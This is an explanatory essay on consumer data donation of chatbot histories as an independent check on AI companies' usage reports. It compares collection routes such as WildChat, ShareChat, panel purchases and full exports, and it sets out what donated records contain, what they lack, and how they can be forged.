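# Data donation by consumers as an independent audit of how AI products are used

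## Who holds the records of AI use, and why researchers turn to users

In data donation, people agree to give researchers the records produced by their own use of a product, whether or not the researchers pay for them. Social media researchers used this method before chatbots became common. With AI products, the donor usually downloads their conversation history from a chatbot such as ChatGPT and gives the file to a research team. The method has drawn interest because almost nobody outside the AI companies can see how people use these systems. People talk to chatbots in private, and the company that runs the chatbot keeps the records.

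### The records a conversation leaves

When someone types a question about two medicines into a chatbot app, the app sends it to the company's servers, where a language model produces a reply. The company stores the question and reply together so that the user can return to the conversation later. This transcript is the part of the record that both the user and the company can see.

The company holds more than the transcript. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists the user's IP address, browser type and settings, the date and time of each request, and how the user interacts with the service. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights nonprofit in Washington, adds that such records may include the version of the system that answered, error logs, refusals, violations of the usage policy, and actions such as asking for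 a fresh answer. Coding tools can produce further data. Anthropic automatically records whether each session of its programming tool, Claude Code, added or deleted any lines of code. Its analysts used these records to check a model's reading of the transcripts, and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or modifying code.

Developer logs are the records of use that an AI company keeps on its own servers, including data that users never see. An export is a file of a user's own data that the service supplies on request. Logs and exports can even contain different conversations. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a chat that a user deletes disappears from the account immediately, and the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The company may keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons, or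 if it has already disconnected the chat from the account. "Temporary" chats don't enter the user's history unless the user saves them, but OpenAI's *Temporary chat FAQ* says the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

### What the developers publish and what they keep back

AI developers publish company usage reports, which give summary statistics from their own logs without releasing the logs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had all published such reports by the end of 2025, and Google followed in July 2026. Some now appear regularly, such as OpenAI's Signals series on how people in different regions and age groups adopt and use ChatGPT.

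For example, Microsoft's report on its chatbot Copilot, *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used a random sample of about 144,000 conversations a day from January to September 2025, 37.5 million in all. It excluded everyone signed in through a business or educational account. A classifier, a program that assigns conversations or messages to categories, gave each conversation one of thirty topics and one of eleven intents, and no human read the conversations. On phones, "Health and Fitness" was the most common topic at every hour of the day. On desktop computers, "Work and Career" overtook "Technology" between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m.

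These results are mainly ranks. They show that health comes first among thirty topics raised by Copilot users on phones, but a health official cannot tell from them whether it accounts for a tenth of conversations or half. Microsoft's later study, *Health Check* by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, analysed over half a million health conversations from January 2026, again from the company's own logs.

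In *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) processed 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026 and estimated that work made up 14% of conversational use. Their pipeline removed identifying details, summarised each conversation, discarded the full text, grouped the summaries into clusters and dropped any cluster with fewer than ten users. Only a small internal team can access the remaining data. The analysis excludes content from the paid version of the Gemini API, which businesses use to build Google's models into their own software. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that this may under-represent professional use.

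Companies' reports on AI use are hard to check against each other because their methods differ. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares three of the studies. Anthropic sorted conversations with Claude into groupings of tasks from O*NET, an American database of occupations. Microsoft, in an earlier study of 200,000 conversations, and OpenAI, in its study of ChatGPT, used a coarser O*NET category but reported their results at different levels of detail. Two reports could therefore disagree because of differences in the users, the products or how the conversations were sorted.

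The companies also choose which categories to report. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent company reports don't mention erotic or pornographic content. Microsoft's list of thirty topics has no heading for it, so readers can't tell from the list how common it is. Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the journalist Eileen Guo that "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' data (*We still don’t know how people are really using AI*). Reuel co-leads a project that pools conversations collected with users' consent.

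### Why the logs stay closed

Companies have serious reasons for withholding the conversations themselves, the first of which is their users' privacy. People ask chatbots for medical advice, use them as therapists and sexual partners, and paste in their employers' confidential documents. Nicholas, who wants researchers to have more access, accepts that sharing such material with outsiders without the users' knowledge could be a very serious violation. He adds that users who feared exposure might stop using chatbots in ways that help them. Court cases show that this fear has some basis. Tom's Guide reported in *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court* that OpenAI was to hand over that many logs in a legal case, down from an initial figure of 120 million. In an earlier dispute involving the *New York Times*, OpenAI objected that an order to retain consumers' chats indefinitely contradicted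 its privacy practices.

Trade secrecy is the other stated reason. A competitor can train a model on the answers of a better one. Nicholas cites researchers at Berkeley who spent about $300 training an open model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. By the researchers' own measure, the model came close to the performance of a leading commercial system.

Companies may also have a less creditable reason to withhold logs, which can reveal that a product works worse than promised or that people use it to do harm. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) argues that the companies best placed to study risks in everyday use have economic and reputational incentives to play them down. It also argues that these companies' exclusive access to interaction logs makes independent verification of safety claims nearly impossible. The paper's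 evidence for the motive is indirect. In its count of research papers up to March 2025, only 4% of the companies' papers on safety and reliability dealt with high-stakes deployment issues such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use. The figure for six leading universities was 6%, so industry was not alone in neglecting these subjects, though the universities also had far less data to work with.

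### The partial openings of 2026

Two developers let outside researchers work with their usage data in 2026, on restricted terms. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group wrote questions about the conversations, such as what kind of guidance a person was asking for. Claude answered these for roughly 250,000 conversations per group, and software tallied the answers or grouped them into clusters. The researchers received the counts and cluster descriptions but no conversations. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Anthropic believes no AI company had previously allowed public, independent studies of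 its own usage data.

The contracts left the researchers free to publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic, and the company released the same outputs to everyone. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists several controls that Anthropic kept. It picked groups with which it already had relationships. It excluded business customers. Its staff read every cluster before release and withheld or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study, mostly to avoid publicising ways around its safeguards. It removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading clusters. Anthropic concedes that such errors are hard to catch when no one can read the underlying conversations.

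OpenAI's scheme places tighter limits on publication. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) invited economists to apply to its Economic Research Exchange, which offers a $25,000 grant, a monthly stipend for an assistant and access to approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers remain independent in design and analysis but must coordinate publication through an OpenAI review. The company ruled out sharing conversation data under any circumstances. It lists fourteen individuals and teams in the first cohort. Under both schemes, the developer chooses which outside researchers take part and does not give them the conversations.

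### Why testing the product does not answer the question

Outsiders can test a chatbot by typing into it. The best-known form of this testing is red teaming, in which testers try to make a system do something it should not, so that the developer can fix the fault. Red teaming can show that a chatbot will give dangerous advice to a determined questioner, but not how often ordinary users ask for such advice.

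Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics made this objection in late 2023, in *Beyond Red Teaming*, an article for Tech Policy Press. They saw three ways to get data on use: voluntary cooperation by the companies, collection independent of them, and legal compulsion. American legislation had stalled. The European Union's Digital Services Act required very large services to share data with researchers, but no generative AI company was then large enough to be covered. The researchers therefore asked companies to make it easy for users to donate their own data, through a simple download or a direct connection. Donation also had a scientific advantage, because researchers can ask donors about their age, attitudes and behaviour. *Beyond Red Teaming* conceded that people willing to donate may not be representative of users, and that no one can directly measure how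 they differ.

They also appealed to the companies' self-interest. If red teaming remained the main source of public knowledge about chatbots, most of that knowledge would come from people trying to make them fail. Data on ordinary use would show what share of all use those failures represent.

Nicholas developed the point for policymakers in August 2024 and called the problem the "use case information gap". In one of his examples, Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from answering election questions anywhere in the world shortly after testers found that leading chatbots often gave wrong information about voting. Nicholas argued that without knowing how many people had been asking Gemini about elections, and what they asked, nobody could tell whether the block was preventing misinformation or making it harder for people to inform themselves. He also worried about harms that no tester would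 think to look for. Journalists and doctors can see a dangerous fad spreading on a public social network, but they would not see a chatbot recommending something equally bizarre in private conversations.

Both documents are now partly out of date, though the distinction between what a system can do and what people do with it still applies. Nicholas wrote in 2024 that no major AI company had published meaningful usage patterns or was publicly known to have shared usage data with outside researchers. Neither statement is true today. He also found that, of five leading chatbots, only ChatGPT let users download their conversations.

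### What makes a check an audit

An audit is an evidence-based check of a stated claim or standard by someone independent of the party being checked. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) use the word more loosely, counting a company's internal teams as auditors, but they also tie auditing to an organisation's claims and insist on a measurable specification. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants because its rate of false alarms differed between racial groups. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another definition, under which a given score should mean the same risk for every group. Because there was no agreed standard, the two sides could reach opposite conclusions from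 the same data.

Under this definition, an auditor could test Microsoft's finding that health is the leading topic on phones. The auditor would need conversations from people who use Copilot on their phones, obtained by a route that Microsoft does not control, and would sort them under the same thirty headings to see whether health came first. A study that only describes what some donors do with a chatbot becomes an audit once someone compares its results with such a claim or standard.

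### The case for donation

Supporters of donation hold that users can supply the evidence such an auditor needs. Their case has five premises and a conclusion.

1. **Public questions depend on facts about actual use.** Legislators increasingly agree. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services, in its *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, recommended that the state mandate transparency in order to build the evidence base on chatbots.
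2. **Outsiders cannot check company usage reports.** The reports rest on developer logs, and the companies do not release the conversations behind their figures.
3. **Users can obtain and lawfully share their records.** Some services offer a download, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to a copy of their personal data.
4. **Those records are complete and genuine enough.** Whatever is missing from a donated file, or altered in it, is too little to change the finding.
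5. **Donors can stand in for users at large.** What researchers find among donors holds, at least after statistical correction, for the people who did not donate.
6. **Donation therefore provides an independent check** on how people use AI products, how the products behave and what they do to people.

What researchers need from donated data depends on the claim they are testing. If a company stated that its chatbot never recommends a dose of a prescription drug, one genuine donated conversation could refute it, whoever the donor was. But to test a claim that one user in a hundred asks for such a recommendation, researchers need donors who resemble the chatbot's other users.

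## What counts as data donation

Researchers have obtained real chatbot conversations by running free chatbots, gathering public links, buying histories from a panel company and asking users for their files. Only some of these routes amount to donation, and the route affects what a collection can show. A record counts as donated when three conditions hold:

- Ordinary use: the person would have had the same conversation, on the same product, if no study had existed.
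- Choice: the person decided to hand the record over.
- Stated purpose: the record went to researchers who had told the person what they wanted it for.

What a record is evidence of depends on whether it came from ordinary use, and researchers have permission to use it only if the person chose to share it for a stated purpose. Payment doesn't breach any of these conditions, since someone who receives $10 for a history that already exists did not type it for the money.

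A ChatGPT export that a user downloads and then uploads to a university's study site meets all three conditions. Most of the large public collections meet at least one of them only loosely.

### A free chatbot in exchange for the logs

To build WildChat, researchers put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers publish demonstrations. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Anyone could use them free, without an account, in exchange for letting the researchers collect the transcripts. According to Ai2, the American research institute that hosts the project's page, the corpus contains a million conversations gathered from April 2023 to April 2024. A later version contains 4.7 million.

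WildChat's users typed their own questions and agreed beforehand to the collection, but it is less clear that WildChat meets the condition of ordinary use. Instead of ChatGPT itself, they used a service that sent their questions straight to OpenAI's models, without whatever hidden instructions ChatGPT adds. Ai2 notes that, as a result, GPT-4 sometimes identified itself as GPT-3 in WildChat but gave its version correctly in ChatGPT's own interface. An auditor therefore can't rely on WildChat to learn how ChatGPT responds to users.

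Nearly 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation, although WildChat had no accounts, so a person who came back on another device may have been counted as a new user. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found 837 WildChat users with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. WildChat conversations averaged 1.7 turns (a turn is one prompt and its reply), compared with 6.0 in the ChatGPT histories that 300 people donated for the same paper. This is partly because only heavy users could join the study, but a sample of WildChat's heavy users still averaged only 2.6 turns.

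WildChat's users were also unusual. Ai2 says the hosting site mainly attracts developers and people connected to IT, which tilts the conversations towards coding. It adds that anonymity may have encouraged conversations that people would avoid on a service requiring registration.

### The observer effect

Karnam and colleagues also object that WildChat's users knew in advance that others would see their conversations. The observer effect is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that someone is recording. Researchers also call it the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone factory near Chicago where a group of closely supervised workers became more productive between 1924 and 1933. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to detect such effects. Most found some evidence, but the studies differed so much that the reviewers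 could infer little about how large the effects are or when they occur.

Some experimental evidence is closer to the case of chatbots. Festic, Buchi and colleagues showed 827 people descriptions of digital surveillance at 19 points over six weeks. Seeing these descriptions made participants less comfortable with seeking information, sharing opinions and disclosing things about themselves online. But people who saw more of this material overall were not reliably less comfortable than people who saw less, and discomfort does not necessarily change what someone types.

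WildChat contains more toxic messages than one would expect if recording mainly made people behave better. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares the share of user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as toxic in several collections. The share was 6.05% for WildChat and 3.08% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations from another public website built to compare models. Both sites recorded their users, so recording alone cannot explain the difference. Who used each site, and how anonymous they felt, may have mattered more.

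People may change their behavior when they know they are being studied, which social scientists call reactivity. Donating a past history largely avoids this because the donor typed it before hearing of the study. The textbook *Bit by Bit* (section 2.3.3, *Nonreactive*) explains that existing records are less prone to reactivity because people either don't know that a system is capturing their data or have grown used to it. Some users may still hold back from a chatbot because they know the company stores what they type, but this affects the developer logs as well as the export, so it shouldn't bias a comparison between the two.

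### A comparison site run by the French state

compar:IA, which the French government opened to the public in October 2024, strains ordinary use further. A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models, side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for the better answer and learns which models produced them. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, according to Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, and about 89% of the material was in French. Visitors tick a box to consent to reuse of their data. They need no account and receive no payment.

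Visitors write most of the prompts themselves, and fewer than 6% of queries use the site's suggestions. But schools and universities use compar:IA widely, which affects the topics. Science, technology and education make up 32% of the topic labels, while health, the leading topic for Copilot users on phones, makes up 3.2%. The two lists of topics differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but students are unlikely to ask many private medical questions in a classroom exercise.

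Donation can also be less voluntary when the site is used in schools. PIX, a national platform for digital skills, has built compar:IA into its course on AI, and Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site through that course in 2026. A pupil whose teacher has assigned the exercise is less free to leave the consent box empty than someone who finds the site at home.

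### Browser extensions that record future use

A browser extension can record people's conversations on products they already use. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes one for Chrome that works with ChatGPT and two common interfaces for other models. It stores each conversation on the user's computer for 24 hours, during which the user can delete it. The extension then sends the conversation to a server, where a script removes names, addresses and phone numbers before the researchers publish it.

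People using the extension chat for their own reasons, so ShareLM is closer to ordinary use than WildChat. However, a banner across the top of the page shows that the extension is recording and includes a button to pause it. The banner is good practice for consent, but it also reminds people that others may read their conversations. The delay lets them remove whatever they least want to share. In a trial with ten people, half opened the control panel to rate or delete conversations.

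The ShareLM collection holds over 2.3 million conversations, but that total includes WildChat and other earlier datasets. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledged that the extension did not yet have many users. New York University researchers warned in Tech Policy Press that fewer people take part in data donation when they must install a custom tool, and that such tools can collect little data from phones, especially iPhones. Leaving out phones would matter because Copilot users raised different topics on phones than on desktop computers.

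Researchers had already used volunteers' browsers to study social media. Volunteers for Mozilla's RegretsReporter recorded what YouTube recommended to them. The Citizen Browser project, run by the nonprofit newsroom The Markup, recorded what a panel of people saw on Facebook, and New York University's Ad Observatory collected the ads that Facebook showed to volunteers. Later, academics and a browser maker built a shared platform for such studies. *Rally and WebScience* (2022) reports that the platform's pilot study, on how people engage with political and COVID-19 news, enrolled 2,709 participants in four months.

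Facebook threatened the New York University researchers with legal action, even though every volunteer had agreed to install their tool. The Tech Policy Press article cites the episode as a reason researchers hesitate to collect data through extensions. A chatbot export carries less of this risk because the company supplies the file.

### Conversations that users made public

ShareGPT was a browser extension that let people publish ChatGPT conversations of their choice. It collected more than 400,000 conversations, and about 90,000 of them became a public dataset before the service closed its data connection. Chatbot companies also offer share buttons, which create a link that lets anyone who has it read the conversation.

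Yan and colleagues built ShareChat from such links. They searched the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages, for addresses that matched the format of each company's share links. An automated browser then opened each page and saved the conversation. ShareChat contains 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dating from April 2023 to October 2025.

These conversations generally came from ordinary use of the companies' real products. Yan and colleagues argue that a person who creates a shareable link shows "a clear intent for public visibility". That is a reasonable defence of reading the page, but it doesn't make the page a donation. Someone who creates a link to show a colleague a useful answer hasn't chosen to share it with researchers, and no researcher has told them how it will be used. It can be used for something far from what they had in mind,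 as when the Berkeley researchers trained a model on shared conversations.

The main distortion is that people choose which conversations to share. Yan and colleagues say the method trades the observer effect for self-selection, and they expect ShareChat to underrepresent mundane tasks and failures. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of ShareChat's user messages, less than half WildChat's rate, and they attribute the low figure to people filtering what they share.

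The way researchers find links introduces another distortion. *sharetrawl*, an extension of ShareChat last updated in September 2026, gathers links from web archives, code repositories and forums. It holds 244,484 conversations from nine platforms. Grok conversations make up a tenth of ShareChat but a third of *sharetrawl*. The maintainers warn that the mix of platforms depends on which links they can discover, so the increase is not evidence that Grok's share of users has grown. They also remove conversations on request, but people who don't know they are in the collection are unlikely to ask.

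The same measurement can give different results in the two kinds of collection. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used one classifier to label how people replied to checkable claims in English-language conversations from ShareChat and WildChat. Users questioned or disputed the chatbot's answer in 30.3% of these replies in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. The collections also contain conversations with different models, so the difference can't be attributed to the collection method alone.

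### Histories bought through a panel company

Measure Protocol pays people to share data about their behaviour and supplies it to researchers. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) uses ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 of Measure Protocol's American users. The histories contain more than 1.1 million prompts from July to October 2025. Participants opted in to each data-sharing task and chose whether to contribute their histories. The researchers received the conversations without direct identifiers.

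This arrangement meets the conditions of ordinary use and choice, but it less clearly meets the condition of a stated purpose, because different people collect and study the histories. Wang and colleagues describe their work as a secondary analysis. They extended a dataset from an earlier study and used it to examine when answers about finance or health become hard to follow. Participants had agreed to contribute for research, but consent that broad covers questions nobody had thought of when they gave it. Whether it satisfies the stated-purpose condition depends on what Measure Protocol told them.

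The main distortion is that a panel of this kind contains only people willing to sell their chat histories, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse. If members expect to sell later conversations too, the observer effect may also return.

### Survey answers and self-reported counts

Like data donors, people who answer surveys choose to take part and do so for a stated purpose, and a survey can reach far more people than a request for files. But survey answers give people's recollections of their use rather than records produced by it. Karnam and colleagues cite research showing that people under-report their use of AI when they worry about how it looks. Volunteers who type researchers' set questions into a chatbot do produce a record, but not of their ordinary use.

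*GPTFootprint* (2025), a study of a tool meant to make users aware of the environmental cost of chatbots, used a method between a survey and a donation. Participants exported their ChatGPT history and loaded it into a short program that counted their queries. They reported only the totals, so the researchers never saw the conversations and could not use them to answer new questions. The researchers also had to trust that each participant had run the program and copied the number correctly. It is safest to treat such totals as survey answers, though they are better evidence than guesses because they don't depend on memory.

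### The first donated chatbot histories

*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is an early study that meets all three conditions. The researchers used flyers on campus to recruit undergraduates at a public research university in the north-eastern United States, 12 in October 2023 and 24 more in January 2024. Each student downloaded a full account export, uploaded it to a secure site and received $10. The 36 files contained 1,631 conversations and 10,536 messages, going back to December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's launch.

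The students donated everything in their accounts rather than chosen excerpts, so the researchers could follow use over time. Activity fell during the spring break, the summer and the December holidays, which the researchers could not have seen from a collection of single shared conversations. Two researchers sorted 1,882 messages by hand into 42 types, such as editing text or correcting the chatbot, and a language model then labelled the whole dataset.

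In the study's most striking result, apologies from ChatGPT predicted heavier use the following week more strongly than any type of completed task did. Because the study covered 42 types of message and only 36 students, this is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding about students in general. A busy period of coursework could also produce both more errors to apologise for and more use. The researchers collected no demographic data, which helped protect the donors but made it impossible to compare them with other students at the same university.

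The table sets these 36 histories beside the other sources.

| Source | Size | Ordinary use | Choice | Stated purpose | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' full exports | 36 students, 10,536 messages | Met | Met | Met | Few volunteers from one campus |
| WildChat | 4.7 million conversations | Strained: a service built to collect logs | Met | Met | Technical users, mostly with one conversation each |
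| compar:IA | Over 600,000 prompts | Strained: visitors come to compare models | Strained in classrooms | Met | Heavy school use |
| ShareLM extension | Few users by 2024 | Strained: users see that it is recording | Met | Met | Observer effect, deletions, little phone use |
| ShareGPT | About 90,000 published conversations | Met | Strained: users chose to publish | Not met | People share what seems worth showing |
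| ShareChat | 142,808 conversations | Met | Strained: users chose to create a link | Not met | As for ShareGPT, plus which links researchers can find |
| Measure Protocol | 2,626 people, 1.1 million prompts | Met | Met | Strained: broad consent, later reuse | People willing to sell their histories |
| Query counts (*GPTFootprint*) | One total per participant | Strained: a total replaces the record | Met | Met | Researchers cannot check the total |
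| Survey answer | Varies | Not met: no record of use | Met | Met | Memory and embarrassment |

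## What a donated record contains, what it lacks and whether it is genuine

A chat history changes on its way from a company's servers to a researcher's computer. The company decides what to put in the export, the donor may take parts out, and the researchers usually remove more. Premise 4 of the case for donation is that these losses and alterations are too small to change the findings.

### One donation from start to finish

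Many studies recruit on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) limited recruitment to Prolific members in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada who had taken part in more than ten studies and said they used ChatGPT. They then excluded anyone who reported having an account for less than a month or using it less than once a week. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a similar website.

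The donor then requests an export. ChatGPT has a button for this, and the file usually arrives by email within minutes, according to Niek de Schipper, a research engineer at the University of Amsterdam. He describes a study at Utrecht University in which 15 humanities students donated their histories through Port, a web application that runs in the donor's browser. Port opened the downloaded file on the student's device, picked out the conversations and displayed them in a searchable table. The researchers received nothing until the student pressed a button to share the data. A research assistant sat with the students to explain the project and solve technical problems. The process took 30 minutes to an hour, and each student received a €15 gift card.

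Researchers at Stanford built a Chrome extension that created the donated file for users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) paid 1,131 users $4 each to complete a survey and offered another $20 for chat histories. The extension saved the conversations on the donor's computer, where the donor could read them and black out sensitive passages before uploading the file at the end of the survey. The 237 people who uploaded files chose which conversations to include. The Chrome Web Store lists a tool by the same lead researcher, updated in November 2025, that collects histories from "chatbot platforms" in general.

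Port and the Stanford extension let donors remove material before the researchers see it. CANDOR, a system built at the Georgia Institute of Technology, removes identifiers after the upload. Each participant gets a personal upload link and chooses which services, kinds of data and dates to share. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) argues that some research needs the content itself. Message lengths and times, for example, can't show whether a message is supportive or hostile. CANDOR stores each participant's choices with the file, so that analysts don't mistake data the donor withheld for data the service never supplied. CANDOR's worked examples use Google searches, TikTok and Spotify rather than chatbots.

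Removing identifiers can also remove evidence. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) collected 1,252 ChatGPT histories through Clickworker, along with each donor's age, gender and country. Software replaced names and places in the conversations with generic placeholders as soon as the files arrived. This gives donors some protection, though not anonymity, but it would prevent a researcher from checking whether a hospital ChatGPT recommended exists. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students, kept only a user number, the title and identifier of each session, the time and the text. Because the dataset omits the name of the model, researchers cannot use it to compare versions of ChatGPT.

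### What a ChatGPT export contains

Karnam and colleagues list the files their donors received from OpenAI. The researchers did not collect the file containing the account holder's name, email address and phone number. The other files held the conversations, a list of conversations the user had shared by link, the user's ratings of replies, and any documents or images the user had uploaded or ChatGPT had generated. Donors were paid $5 for their conversations, which were required, and could earn up to $5 more by adding the other files.

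The conversations come in JSON, a plain-text format that labels each piece of data. The example below is an invented, simplified record of one reply.

```json
{
  "conversation_id": "c-1042",
  "title": "Painkillers and cold medicine",
  "message": {
    "id": "m-0007",
    "role": "assistant",
    "create_time": "2026-03-14T22:41:09Z",
    "model": "gpt-5-2",
    "status": "finished",
    "content_type": "text",
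    "text": "Check whether the cold medicine already contains ibuprofen."
  }
}
```

The user's question would have its own record, with "user" as the role. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) describes a third role, "tool", which marks messages from something the chatbot used, such as a web search. The recorded times let researchers study habits that donors might not remember accurately. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues used them to measure how much of each person's use fell between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m.

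An export can contain things that the donor never noticed. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied exports from 310 ChatGPT users. The files recorded about 1.2 million web addresses that ChatGPT's searches had returned, but its answers cited only 13.3% of them. An auditor can use these records to check whether a claim in an answer came from a page that the search returned but ChatGPT did not cite. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined the notes that ChatGPT saves about a user for later conversations. It found about 2,050 notes in the histories of 80 donors, who had asked for only 84 of them.

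### How other services' records differ

Amani and colleagues also collected exports from users of Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and had to convert four formats into one. The table compares the exports on two things an auditor might need.

| Service | Donors | Results broken down by model | Searches with the query recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 310 | Yes | About 37% |
| Claude | 102 | No | About 96% |
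| Grok | 100 | Yes | About 91% |
| DeepSeek | 101 | Yes | About 90% |

The last column follows from the paper's counts. ChatGPT's exports contained 48,226 search queries, an average of 3.07 for each prompt with a recorded query. About 15,700 prompts therefore had a recorded query, but ChatGPT searched the web in 42,273 turns. An analyst who assumed that no query meant no search would miss most of ChatGPT's searches. Amani and colleagues give DeepSeek's queries as an example of a missing field, but their counts imply that most were present.

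Their results for individual models are blank for Claude, which suggests that its exports did not identify the model. An auditor testing whether a new version of Claude gave worse answers than the last would have to guess the version from the date, and would sometimes be wrong because users could often choose between models.

Researchers can also obtain Gemini histories, at least through a commercial panel, since the Measure Protocol data included them. For Character.AI, the researchers' own extension, rather than a company's export format, determined what they received.

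### What the record leaves out

Exports lack deleted chats and unsaved temporary ones, so if people delete what embarrasses them, donated histories will understate sensitive uses.

A record donated from one service also lacks the person's use of other services. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured how often Prolific workers used ChatGPT to answer researchers' questions. They asked people who had already donated ChatGPT histories to upload their Prolific records, then looked for ChatGPT messages sent while a person was working on a study. They found that ChatGPT had helped with 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1%, a figure that leaves out any help from other AI services.

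Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues counted only submissions made between a donor's first and last visible ChatGPT messages, so that they would not mistake missing data for an absence of AI use. But a submission would still look unaided if the worker had deleted the relevant chat or used a second ChatGPT account. The researchers also had no histories from other chatbots, which 312 of the 408 workers used more than once a month. The 1% therefore covers only visible ChatGPT use, and the figure for all AI use could be higher. However, the researchers point out that their sample contained only weekly ChatGPT users, which may make the estimate higher than it would be for all Prolific workers, so they could not tell whether it was too high or too low overall.

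A donated transcript doesn't contain all the instructions that the company gave the model. To test how much these instructions matter, Amani and colleagues used 1,000 donated prompts and copies of OpenAI's instructions that outsiders had extracted and published. OpenAI's o4-mini model searched the web for 634 of the prompts under its own instructions, and for 478 when given the search instructions written for another model, GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched for only 140 of them, so the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Someone comparing the two models from donated transcripts could still attribute the whole difference to the models, when part of it came from their instructions.

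Companies also test different versions of a product on different users at the same time. None of the files that Karnam and colleagues list records which version a user was given. Two donors whose records name the same model on the same day may therefore have used different versions, and an analyst could mistake the effect of the version for a difference between the donors. Changes over time cause a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues studied November 2022 to January 2025 and could not see whether Character.AI had changed its design or moderation rules in that time. If the conversations became more intimate, the cause might be the company's decisions rather than the users' habits.

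The list of files also omits safety flags, the marks that a company's systems put on worrying conversations. A donated conversation about suicide can show what the chatbot replied, but not whether the company's systems flagged the conversation, whether an employee read it, or whether the company later suspended the account. Researchers who relied on the transcript alone might conclude that the company had done nothing when it had acted.

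An export does not show what the user did with an answer either. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues could see that ChatGPT had answered a question from a study but couldn't verify that the worker had submitted that answer. Developer logs often have the same gap.

This gap matters more for personal agents, which can send email or buy things through a user's connected accounts. To check what an agent did, an auditor would need the user's instruction, the permissions the user gave, each action the agent took and its result. Amani and colleagues studied only web search and left agents that plan and act over long periods to future work. If an agent's export omitted its actions, a donor could add records from the connected accounts, such as sent emails and orders. Researchers could then match these records to the export by time, as Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues matched ChatGPT messages to Prolific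 submissions. But an email sent by the agent might look the same as one the user wrote, unless one of the services recorded which of them sent it.

### Testing an export for gaps

*Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) offers a checklist for planning a study, which includes confirming that what researchers want to measure appears in every file format in the export. Researchers may have to repeat this check because companies change their exports. Zhao and colleagues warn that files obtained in different years may have different structures.

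Researchers can also request exports of accounts whose history they already know. Mousavi, Zannettou and colleagues did this with Instagram, Facebook and X in *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?* (2026). Two of the researchers opened accounts, paid for the ad-free version for a month and then returned to the version with ads, requesting an export at each stage. After the switch to ad-free, Instagram's export no longer included four of its seven advertising-only files, while X's still included all six of its own.

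The same method would work for a chatbot. A tester could hold a fixed set of conversations, delete some, make others temporary, switch models partway through and then check what the export contained. This would show whether the export omitted anything the tester had done, but it would not reveal internal records the tester had never seen, such as safety flags.

### Forged, bought and duplicate files

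Anyone can change a JSON file in a text editor. A dishonest donor could invent conversations, buy someone else's history or submit the same file twice. Payment gives people a reason to do so, and Stanford's $20 bonus was five times the fee for its survey.

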